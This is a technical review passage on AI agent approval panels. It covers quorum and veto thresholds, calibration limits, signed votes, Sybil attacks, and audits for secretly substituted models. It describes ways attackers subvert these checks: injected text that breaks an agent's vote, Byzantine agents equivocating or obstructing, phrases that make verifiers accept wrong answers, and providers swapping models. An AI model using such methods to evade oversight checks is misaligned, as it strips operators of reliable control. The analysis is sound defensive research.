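A more basic difficulty is that reliable labels are easiest to get for requests a program can check, and those requests don't need a panel. Experts must label the rest by hand. A calibration set made mostly of easily checked requests may therefore underestimate e where a panel matters most.

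### Rare failures and chosen requests

Rare joint failures take many cases to measure. If an operator tests n invalid requests and none fools more than e honest agents, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean run of 500 cases supports an upper limit of 0.6%. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, and one in a million takes about three million. He and Yu acknowledge that a few hundred examples cannot support a one-in-a-million claim. With a 30-day expiry and fresh cases each time, an operator would have to find and label about 3,000 new invalid requests a month to support even the one-in-1,000 limit.

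He and Yu also define e for a whole class of requests more strictly than they estimate it. The definition requires the limit to hold for every invalid request in the class at once, but their worked example estimates a number of endorsements that at least 95% of invalid requests stay within. Suppose 2% of invalid requests fool six honest agents and the rest fool at most two. The definition gives e = 6, but with enough test cases the estimate would be e = 2. A ten-agent panel with q = 6 would then look safe, although it would certify 2% of invalid requests.

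An attacker who finds a request in that 2% can keep submitting similar ones and succeed every time. He and Yu acknowledge that an average over routine requests offers no protection against an attacker who chooses requests after the calibration. They suggest either using a limit that holds for everything the attacker could submit or counting the agents the attacker could influence as part of f.

Testing a sample of requests can't establish a limit that holds for every request an adversary might submit, and raising f requires many more agents. With f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, eight agents are enough. If an attacker could take over three more agents, f would rise to 4 and the panel would need 17. Fewer are needed if the attacker can only mislead those three agents and their signing code still refuses to sign two conflicting votes. The designer can then add three to both e and u instead of to f,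 and 14 agents are enough.

### Evidence from a related prototype

*The Honest Quorum Problem* describes a method but reports no experimental results. Its worked example uses invented figures for two panels of seven agents, with f = 1. For a panel of copies, e = 5 and u = 2, so q would have to be more than 6 and at most 4, which is impossible. For a mixed panel, e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example shows how a lower e would help, but it assumes that mixing models lowers e. He and Yu describe how to test this assumption by changing only the model, provider, prompt, document source or tools on the same cases.

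He and Yu (2026) had tested a related design a month earlier in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, using 500 proposed changes to databases, access rights and software deployments, all generated from templates. One unsafe change would delete files from a volume that held the only usable backup. The main panel had two, four or seven agents, depending on the risk. It mixed different models, gave each agent a role such as security auditor, and let some roles veto a change.

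| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel with roles and vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The drop from 21.0% to 0.3% doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models, because the panels also differed in model strength. The one-model panel used a compact, fast model, while the models available to the mixed panel included two frontier models from different providers. Stronger members could account for much of the difference. Detailed roles mattered too. When He and Yu replaced them with generic ones, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. Since both kinds of error increased, the detailed roles probably made the agents better judges, and they may also have made the agents' errors more independent.

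The 0.3% is also less certain than it looks. It corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, but those trials were 120 unsafe cases run five times each. Even if the panel had rejected all 120 cases every time, it could still approve up to about 2.5% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. The reported interval of 0% to 0.8% comes from resampling the same 120 cases, so it can't reflect kinds of failure absent from them.

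The prototype limits the correlation between any two agents on a panel, but as Panels A and B show, this does not control how often a whole quorum fails. The correlation estimates were also rough, because the calibration set contained only 30 unsafe cases across three technical areas. In a simulation, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 increased unsafe approvals from 0.1% to 8.4%. But the simulation used a standard formula, the Gaussian copula, that derives all joint failures from individual error rates and pairwise correlations. It could not represent a hidden cause that rarely operates but misleads every agent when it does.

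Both authors list OpenKedge.io as their affiliation. OpenKedge, which He and Yu introduced in *OpenKedge* (2026), is a protocol that requires AI agents to submit proposed changes for checking before the changes reach a live system. The June prototype runs within it, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* describes itself as part of the same research programme. He and Yu therefore have an interest in showing that systems need such checks. This matters little for the theorems, which anyone can verify, but it makes an independent test of the prototype more important. The paper also withholds the names of the models it tested, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

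Kohli's nine-model panel was unanimously wrong on 2.9% of the items in one test, which gives a rough independent indication of how large e can be. If wrong answers counted as wrong endorsements, e would be 9 at 98% confidence, and no quorum of nine agents could meet the first condition. e should be lower for requests that clearly violate a written policy than for those test items, which were often ambiguous.

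## Minority veto in panels of language models

A minority veto lets a few rejections block a decision, which can help a panel that approves too many bad requests. The rule suits voters who often approve bad work but seldom reject good work, as language models tend to do.

### Why models approve too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured this tendency on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs from high-school courses. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote comments on the programs and judged whether every comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

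Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. A judge with this bias can still have high overall accuracy, because one that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

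Some models are more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, cites one model trained to score mathematical answers that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A veto would make a panel of such models worse, so an operator should measure both error rates before adopting a veto. The review also reports that an attacker can make models accept more wrong answers using single symbols or stock opening phrases. These raised the average share of wrong answers that Llama-3-70B accepted to 80.6%, though the figure for GPT-4o was only 14.6%.

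### A veto by four of fourteen judges

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate each model's *precision*, the share of its comments that are valid, without having people label them all. They measured a voting rule's error as the gap between its estimate and the precision calculated from human labels. The table gives the largest gap among the six labelled models, in percentage points.

| Method | 9.7% of votes missing | 3.5% missing, after repair |
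|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | – |
| Majority (at least 8 of 14 accept) | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Votes were missing when a judge's output did not fit the required format or did not match the comment it was judging. The repair recovered many of them by matching approximate wording and line numbers. It cut the majority's error by 10 points, so comparing the majority's original error of 14.8 points with the veto's 2.8 greatly overstates the veto's benefit. On the repaired data, the veto's error was 2 points lower than the majority's. The 17.6-point error came from a judge that estimated one model's precision at 75.2% when it was 92.8% according to the human labels, so agreeableness doesn't explain that error either.

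Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four because it gave the lowest maximum error on the six labelled models. They therefore used the same labels to choose the threshold and to measure its error, and did not confirm the 2.8 on fresh data. In an appendix, they describe the 4.4 as a result on held-out data, but do not explain how they could have chosen the threshold without those labels.

Precision estimated with the veto can be close to the true value even though the veto misses most invalid comments. The veto rejected 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. At these rates, if 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would block 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones, and let 52 invalid comments through. The estimated precision would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%, because the blocked valid comments nearly offset the accepted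 invalid ones in the total. On a panel deciding access rights, wrongly rejecting a valid request would not undo the harm of approving an invalid one.

The other method in *Beyond Consensus* keeps the biased judges and corrects their totals. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. If a model's true precision is 80%, the judge will accept

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 91.8%

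of its comments. Someone who knows the judge's two rates can work back from 91.8% to 80%. Jain and colleagues estimated these rates for all 14 judges with a regression based on human labels. Without any labels, its maximum error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments were enough to match the best voting rule, and with labels for five, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2 is an average over the choice of the sixth model, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results, so the regression's advantage is smaller than it looks. The regression also needs a lot of labelling, since annotating five models' comments took about 200 hours. It estimates how many comments are invalid, not which ones, so an operator could use it to estimate how many bad requests a panel approves but not to decide whether to approve a particular request.

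### How many endorsements approval requires

If v rejections block a request and all N agents vote, approval requires N − v + 1 endorsements, or eleven when N = 14 and v = 4. In that case, a valid output is approved even if three agents, hostile or mistaken, reject it, and an invalid one is blocked if at most ten agents endorse it. On the four-agent access-rights panel, the quorum of three is equivalent to a veto by two.

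When everyone votes, a veto is therefore a high quorum described from the other side, and the conditions from the honest quorum problem become

f + u < v ≤ N − f − e

A low veto threshold v stops more invalid requests but also lets a smaller group of agents block valid ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, shows how large this trade-off can be. When one flag from any of twelve voters was enough, the group caught 99.5% of the bad citations but also flagged 88.1% of the good ones. Requiring seven flags lowered these figures to 77.9% and 19.1%.

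The right v also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each agent wrongly rejects 4% of valid requests, independently of the others. A veto by four agents would block 0.2% of valid requests on a panel of 14, but 14% on a panel of 50. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the same effect when a proof is checked repeatedly and one flagged error is enough to reject it. More checks find more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones.

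Shared mistakes weaken a veto further. If each of 14 judges independently rejected 25% of invalid comments, at least four judges would reject any given invalid comment 48% of the time. The veto in *Beyond Consensus* caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, partly because many of them drew few rejections or none.

### What a missing vote means

A veto and a quorum are no longer equivalent when some agents don't vote, because a missing vote counts as acceptance under a veto but as rejection under a quorum. Jain and colleagues also tried a rule that required ten of the 14 judges to accept a comment. It did slightly worse than the veto because missing votes counted against comments that were mostly valid.

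An adversary can exploit either treatment:

| Request | Votes if everyone replies | What the adversary does | Veto by 4 | Quorum of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 9 endorse, 5 reject | Silences two agents that would reject | Approved | Blocked |
| Valid | 12 endorse, 2 reject | Has two agents withhold their endorsements | Approved | Blocked |

The first attack doesn't require control of any agent. Judges sometimes lose their votes through formatting errors, so an attacker might only need to include text in the request that disrupts an agent's output. Overloading the agent's provider until the deadline passes would also work.

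A pure veto has two further weaknesses. If the network splits the panel in half and silence counts as assent, the two halves could approve conflicting requests, because approval does not require endorsements from overlapping quorums. The result is also harder to prove. Eleven signed endorsements show that at most three other agents can have rejected the request, but no set of signatures shows that a fourth rejection never arrived, so whoever counts the votes could discard one.

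A panel can combine the two rules by requiring, for example, at least nine endorsements and fewer than four rejections from its 14 agents. Up to five agents can then be offline without blocking a request that nobody opposes. Requiring nine endorsements also prevents conflicting certificates if up to three agents are Byzantine. An attacker who silences dissenters still needs nine endorsements, but the invalid request in the table would have them.

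### Obstruction

If v rejections block a request, v Byzantine agents can block every request. Fewer are enough when honest agents also reject by mistake. With v = 4, for example, two Byzantine agents can block any request that two honest agents wrongly reject. The Byzantine agents' rejections may look like ordinary caution. Berdoz and colleagues found that one Byzantine agent could stall most of their number games, even though no agent had a formal veto.

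Honest agents can also cause deadlock if each applies a different standard. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a small experiment at the bank Grupo Santander in which six agents reviewed six designs for Byzantine consensus protocols. Three agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three ran GPT-4, and each had its own priority, such as simplicity or rigorous proof. All six designs had already passed a check of the basic requirements.

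When any agent could veto a design, the group accepted none of the six designs. Agents objected to the proofs of the efficient designs and to the inefficiency of those with clear proofs. When the group averaged the agents' scores instead, it accepted all six.

The agents then drew up a compromise rule that counted an objection only if it named a concrete flaw that others could check. Two designs passed under this rule, and three passed after the agents adjusted its settings. The rule also included other filters, so the effect of requiring a checkable flaw is unclear. The experiment was run only once and included no unacceptable designs, so it can't show whether any of the rules would have stopped a bad one.

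The compromise also lets a Byzantine agent obstruct the panel. An objection stands until the agent that raised it withdraws it or acknowledges a rebuttal. A Byzantine agent can refuse to do either, so someone else has to decide whether the objection is sound.

### Checking the reason for a rejection

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a method that rejects a solution if it confirms even one error, and tested it on solutions to mathematical problems. The method first searches a solution for specific errors, looking at the whole text and then at smaller and smaller parts. It then checks whether each claimed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

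This method was compared with repeated votes by the same model, with both limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 38% to 70% on one set of competition problems and from 36% to 58% on research-level problems. Adding more votes soon stopped helping. The model was also much better at judging a specific claimed error than a whole solution, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.68 on the research-level problems.

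This is the best evidence here for requiring reasons, but it concerns honest mistakes. A Byzantine agent could invent an error to convince the checker. If the checker is a single model, an attacker could also focus on making it dismiss genuine objections. Mathematical errors also usually appear in the text, while the problem with an access request may be a fact it omits.

An access-rights panel could require an agent to cite a policy clause when it rejects something, not only when it withdraws a rejection. A program can check that the clause exists, but judging whether it applies may still take a model or a person.

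### Sending vetoes to a person

If a person reviews every veto, v Byzantine agents can no longer block a valid request permanently. At the rates reported in *Beyond Consensus*, and assuming the person makes no mistakes, 1,000 comments would produce 65 vetoes. The person would restore 42 valid comments and confirm 23 rejections.

Attackers can still waste the reviewer's time. If four Byzantine agents reject everything, all 1,000 comments go to the reviewer. The operator can record which agents' vetoes the reviewer keeps overturning and suspend those agents, but an honest but cautious agent may build up a similar record.

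### Limiting vetoes to irreversible actions

The argument for limiting vetoes to irreversible actions comes from weighing the harm of each kind of error, not from experiments. In the example of 1,000 comments, the veto blocks 42 valid comments to stop 23 invalid ones. This is better than approving everything only if a wrong approval does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Deleting the only usable backup easily meets this condition, but a change that an engineer can undo in a minute may not.

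Changes to access rights are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. An operator can withdraw write access after an hour, but cannot undo everything that someone did with it. A minority veto is poorly suited to revoking a stolen key, because a few Byzantine agents could block the revocation and keep the key working. A program should classify each request by the action it performs rather than by its description, since an attacker could describe a deletion as reversible.

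### A veto held by a rule-based checker

A program outside the panel can also hold the veto. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested such a program on fact-checking. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) read a claim and its evidence, then voted on whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting". For example, it rejected "face masks cause hypoxia" with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use by patients with lung disease.

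The checker splits a claim into smaller ones and uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the evidence for each. The last step is the only rule-based one. It changes any one-sided verdict to "conflicting" if the evidence for at least one of the smaller claims is mixed. The checker flagged 13 of the panel's 28 errors, but also 21 of 100 claims whose evidence was one-sided.

| Method | Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict | Accuracy on one-sided claims |
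|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three judges | 18.7% | 78% |
| Veto by any judge that votes "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
| Veto by the checker | 10.0% | 65% |
| One-sided verdicts only at average confidence of 0.90 or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| Veto by the checker, plus a confidence threshold of 0.85 | 8.7% | 64% |

The checker did no better than letting any single judge veto. Combining it with a confidence threshold was not reliably better than using a threshold alone. The labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one considered three truly conflicting and the other considered two, but none of the claims they picked were the same.

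A checker that reads only structured fields avoids some of these problems. For example, it could refuse any request for more than eight hours of write access, regardless of any persuasive text in the request. It can safely have its own veto if the rule has no legitimate exceptions. However, fixed rules can miss unsafe changes, and the policy rules in He and Yu's prototype let through about a third of them.

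### Errors that no agent sees

A veto can only block a decision that at least one agent rejects. Xu examined the votes behind 27 of the panel's 28 errors. In 13 cases, the majority outvoted a judge that declined to take a side. In the other 14, all three judges chose the same wrong side, so no veto threshold would have prevented the error.

A veto also fails in larger panels when every model makes the same error, as all nine of Kohli's models did on some items. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid comments by one count and about 29% by another. Lowering v to 1, so that a single judge can veto a comment, would still let these through. It would also block up to 42% of the valid comments, because only 58% were accepted by every judge.

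Asking agents a different question can reveal some errors that they miss when they give a verdict. Xu showed newer models the same claims and evidence without their earlier verdicts, and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They seldom answered yes for claims they had correctly judged one-sided.

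Instructions can matter more than the voting rule. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 29% of conflicting claims with Xu's main prompt, which explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", and on 63% with a prompt that only named and briefly described the four labels. When the model had to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict, the figure fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of one-sided claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. An access-rights panel could likewise ask its agents to list the evidence against a request before they vote, though this may also produce more false objections.

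A person who reviews only disputed votes will never see a unanimous mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) uses a model of nine voters to calculate when this matters. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure misleads most of them. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can check some of the verdicts.

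If a shared failure makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. If it makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, random checks do better, leaving 9.41% wrong compared with 9.98%, because near-unanimous errors are more common and checks of close votes miss them.

In the 90% case, if the voters' errors are otherwise independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 24% of the time and a five-to-four verdict about 21%. Ranking the checks by how much error each is expected to remove leaves the fewest verdicts wrong, 6.73%, but it requires good estimates of how often shared failures occur and how many voters they mislead. An operator without those estimates can send a person the vetoes and a random sample of unanimous approvals.

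## What a cryptographic identity proves about an agent

Quorum and veto rules depend on vote counts, so they work only if each vote comes from a different agent that is entitled to cast it. A digital signature shows which key signed a vote, but linking that key to a particular model, or showing that its owner holds no other keys, requires other evidence.

### How an agent signs a vote

Suppose one of the four agents on the access-rights panel endorses a request for eight hours of write access. Its vote goes through five steps:

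1. *Key creation.* A signing program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. *Registration.* The operator adds the public key to a register of agents that may vote.
3. *Writing the vote.* The model gives its verdict. The signing program puts the verdict in a record with the round number, a digest of the request, an identifier for the current state of the system, and a digest of the evidence and policy.
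4. *Signing.* The program converts the record to a standard sequence of bytes and computes a signature from those bytes and the private key. Without a standard sequence, two programs could store the same fields in a different order, and a valid signature would fail the check.
5. *Verification.* The counting program looks up the public key, checks the signature, and checks that the digests and round number match the case being decided.

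The request digest stops anyone from passing off an endorsement of eight hours as one of eighty. The round number stops an old vote from counting again. In He and Yu's design, honest agents treat two requests as the same case only if the round, request, system state and evidence all match. A certificate therefore can't combine judgments based on different evidence, so agents that gather evidence separately must pool it before they vote.

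A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. If an endorsement and a rejection from the same round are both signed with the same key, together they prove equivocation to anyone who sees them. They do not prove malice, because an honest agent's signing program could crash, lose its record of the first vote and sign a conflicting one. To avoid this, the program can save each vote to disk before sending it.

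A vote that a planted sentence has swayed passes all these checks too.

### Who holds the key

If an agent can read its own private key, planted instructions could get the agent to reveal it. A separate signing program avoids this, because the model sends it only a verdict and never sees the key.

The signing program signs any verdict it receives, so an attacker who controls the code between the model and that program can turn a rejection into an endorsement without stealing the key. If all four signing programs run on one server, anyone who takes over that server can produce a complete certificate. Running them on separate machines with separate administrators makes this much harder.

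### A worked proposal for signed decisions

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026), an agent system stops when its behaviour drifts too far from an approved baseline. A person, not the system, must then decide whether it continues, and the system stores the decision in a signed record. The signers are people rather than agents, but a panel could check its agents' votes in much the same way.

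The record has two parts. The system supplies the evidence: the time, a random event number, the cause of the stop, a measure of the drift, and digests of the baseline and the activity log. The person supplies their identity, a decision (resume, refuse or recalibrate), a reason and a scope. One signature covers both parts, so nobody can alter either without invalidating it. The verifier then makes five checks:

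- The signature matches the public key of the person named in the record.
- That person is on the register.
- The operator had not revoked the person's key by the time of the event.
- The time in the record is within five minutes of the verifier's clock.
- The verifier has not already accepted a record with this event number.

Fernandez created 200 valid records and attacked each in nine ways. Five changed a field in the evidence, two forged the signature, one replaced the signer's name, and one submitted the record six minutes later. The verifier caught all 1,800 attempts.

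This is a useful test of the code, but eight of the nine attacks fail for the same reason, a signature that doesn't match the record. None of the attacks changed the decision, such as from "refuse" to "resume", although the signature covers that field too.

The time limit alone doesn't stop someone from reusing a valid record. In another test, Fernandez submitted one valid record 1,000 times within the five minutes, and a verifier without the event-number check accepted every submission, while one with the check accepted only the first.

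For important decisions, the system can require signatures from k of n people. Fernandez tested this with three registered signers and 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker with one real key forged a second signature, and in another, the same signer appeared twice. The verifier gave the expected result for all 7,000 events, and one key was never enough when the threshold was two.

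These tests leave out several problems that matter for a panel:

- *Stolen keys and bad decisions.* Fernandez puts stolen keys outside the scope of the design. A malicious decision by a registered signer also passes every check, though the signer cannot later deny having made it.
- *Invented evidence.* None of the five checks compares the digests in the record with the system's own files, so a signer could sign false evidence. A panel's counting program should compute the digests itself.
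- *Conflicting decisions.* Suppose two of three signatures are enough. A dishonest signer could sign "resume" with one colleague and "refuse" with the other. A single verifier would reject the second record for reusing the event number, but two verifiers with separate lists could each accept one.
- *Missing signers.* Fernandez proves that every stop leads to a decision, but the proof excludes cases in which a signing device is unreachable.

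The main experiment did not involve people either. The simulated system stopped 3,812 times and needed a signed decision in almost half of those cases. A fixed rule generated each decision in the name of one signer, and at the default settings the decision was always "resume". If software could sign for a person in a real system, the signature would no longer show that a person had made the decision.

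### What signatures add to agreement protocols

Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let a group agree despite any number of traitors if messages arrive on time. In 1983, Dolev and Strong published a protocol for this in which a leader broadcasts a value to the group. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains the protocol by starting with a simpler version that fails.

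In the simpler version, meant to tolerate one traitor, the leader signs a value and sends it to everyone. Each agent that receives it forwards it in a second round. A Byzantine leader can stay silent at first, then send a value to one honest agent at the end of the second round. That agent accepts the value but has no time to forward it, so the others conclude that the leader sent nothing.

In Dolev and Strong's protocol, every agent adds its signature to a value before forwarding it. In round k, an agent accepts a value only if it carries signatures from k different agents, including the leader. The protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, where f is the maximum number of faulty agents. A value accepted in the last round therefore has f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest agent that has already sent the value to everyone. As a result, all honest agents end up with the same set of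 values. If the set contains exactly one value, they adopt it, and otherwise they adopt a fixed default.

With ten agents, seven of them traitors, this protocol takes eight rounds, and the three honest agents still agree. Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no protocol tolerating f traitors can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, with or without signatures. But the three honest agents agree only on what the leader sent. If the group then votes on whether to approve it, the seven traitors can supply all seven endorsements needed for a quorum among ten agents.

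The guarantee also covers only agents that take part in every round. The software that changes an account's access may read the result later, when it can't check whether the signatures arrived in the right round. Decentralized Thoughts points out that the protocol does not work for such outside readers if half or more of the agents are Byzantine.

The larger problem is timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks in which a limit on message delay exists but is unknown, or is known but holds only some of the time. In these networks, tolerating f Byzantine processors requires more than 3f processors in total, even with signatures. If designers assume a limit that is too short, the protocol may soon treat every working processor as faulty. This is a practical concern for language models, which can take from seconds to minutes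 to answer.

Signatures don't stop a Byzantine agent from endorsing two conflicting decisions. Suppose a panel of three agents, A, B and C, needs two endorsements to decide whether to change access to an account. B is Byzantine, and A and C temporarily can't reach each other. B sends A a signed endorsement of the change and sends C a signed endorsement of leaving the account unchanged. Neither A nor C can wait for the other, which may have crashed, so each adds its own endorsement to B's and completes a certificate. When A and C reconnect, the signatures prove that B equivocated, but the account may already have changed.

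### One operator with many keys

The bounds on f assume that the group knows how many separate participants it has. In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains many votes by creating many identities. A computer can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, so one operator could register ten keys for ten copies of the same agent. The register would show ten voters, but the operator could direct all of them, and one misleading phrase might fool them all. An operator with enough keys for a quorum can approve any request alone.

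Sybil attacks take their name from Douceur's 2002 paper on file-sharing and storage networks, *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur argues that without a central authority, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A participant with no authority to rely on can test newcomers itself or trust other participants to vouch for them.

A test might require each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ten newcomers. The tests must run at the same time, or the attacker can use the same computer to pass them one after another under different identities. For language-model agents, such a test would measure how much an operator can spend, since anyone can pay to run ten copies of a model in parallel.

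Vouching has a similar weakness. If a group admits any newcomer that three members vouch for, an attacker with three identities in the group can vouch for any number of others. Douceur also shows that an attacker with the resources for only one identity can gain several if members test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each set of three and gain four in total.

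### Limiting the number of keys

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An authority checks each operator and issues keys | Keys per operator | Errors or dishonesty by the authority, and operators that use the same model |
| Every key requires a deposit | Keys that an attacker can afford | Attackers who expect to gain more than they pay |
| Each provider gets one vote | Votes from copies of one company's models | Related models from different companies, and false claims about the provider |

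A company that runs its own panel is already the authority, because it creates the agents and their keys. Sybil attacks mainly threaten panels that outsiders can join. But even on an internal panel, anyone who can edit the register can add voters. Fernandez addresses this by treating any change to the register as a decision that needs a signature.

Requiring a deposit for each key makes the attack cost money, but possibly not enough to deter it. Suppose a panel has ten honest agents and anyone can join for $1,000 per key. If an attacker adds five keys, the panel has fifteen agents, and the attacker controls one more than the four Byzantine agents that the 3f + 1 bound allows. The attack costs $5,000, and write access to a company's live system may be worth far more.

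The panel can also confiscate deposits as a penalty. Two conflicting votes signed with one key are enough proof for a program to do this automatically, but a single vote for a bad request is not. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, mentions a proposed standard, ERC-8033, that combines deposits with sealed votes.

Giving each provider one vote stops an operator from gaining influence by adding copies. A panel then needs at least four providers to tolerate one Byzantine vote. Two unrelated operators that use the same company's model would have to share a vote. Models from different companies would count separately, even though they could have a common ancestor. The rule also depends on knowing which model each agent runs.

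### Detecting a substituted model

Operators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider could secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways for a customer to detect this:

- *Asking the model.* Models often named their family and developer, but rarely gave their size correctly. Providers can also change the answer by adding an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" to the prompt.
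- *Classifying the text.* Earlier work could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies of themselves, their classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.
- *Comparing distributions.* A statistical test compared many answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, it detected the substitution no more often than it would raise a false alarm.
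- *Matching exact outputs.* Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

A provider can also recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are a stronger signal than text alone, but many providers don't reveal them.

An October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies reports better results with text alone. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the claimed model locally and measure how surprising each API response is to it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the local model gives it, so unlikely tokens score higher. The score for a whole response is

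z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all responses together. The method therefore chooses the temperature that centres the scores on zero, then counts the responses that score above 3, which should be rare if they came from the claimed model. An API fails the audit if more than five to eight of its 200 responses score this high. The exact limit depends on the model and type of request, and comes from local runs under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

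Mei and colleagues tested audits of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The audits wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the responses, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst on long answers from an earlier Qwen release on its developer's own platform, detecting that model at most 7% of the time even when it wrote a quarter of the responses. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

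The audit needs the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it for closed models such as Claude or GPT. It detects a pattern across many responses, so it can't show which model cast a particular vote. If a provider substituted another model in 1% of cases, about two of 200 responses would come from the substitute, too few to fail the audit. The audit is therefore better at catching a provider that uses a cheaper model for many requests than an attacker who changes the model for one important decision.

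The audit also raises false alarms. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary user settings. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove substitution.

### Hardware attestation

*Attestation* offers more direct evidence of which model is running. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware computes a digest of the software and model weights loaded there, then signs a report with the manufacturer's built-in key. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected one.

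This report can be connected to a vote if the agent's signing key is created inside the protected area and the matching public key is included in the report. Votes signed with the signing key then come from the attested software, as long as the hardware is secure. Xia and colleagues list a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-7913, that lets blockchain programs check signatures made with such keys.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without protection:

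| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |

These delays are negligible for a panel that may take minutes to decide, although they could be different for a large model spread over many chips. The main obstacle is that providers have to offer attestation. They also have to publish enough about their software and weights for customers to know which digest to expect, and customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

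A provider could publish the digest of a closed model without releasing its weights. Customers would then know whether the model had changed since they last tested it. This would be more reliable than repeating a fixed set of test questions.

Attestation does not show that a model judges well or resists planted instructions. It covers the system prompt only if the digest includes it. Matching digests show that two agents run the same weights, but different digests don't show that their models are independent, because changing a single number in the weights produces a new digest.

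### Recording a model's ancestry

Identity records could help if they stated where each model came from. Developers have proposed many agent identity systems for the Ethereum blockchain, but few of the proposals are complete. Xia and colleagues catalogue 70 Ethereum standards and proposals that affect AI agents. Of the 13 that deal with agents directly, only two had reached final status. Xia and colleagues add that some drafts are already in use, so a proposal's status is a poor guide to its adoption.

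One of the proposals, ERC-8004, sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. Another, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. Records of individual agents, including these, do not reveal faults that several agents share.

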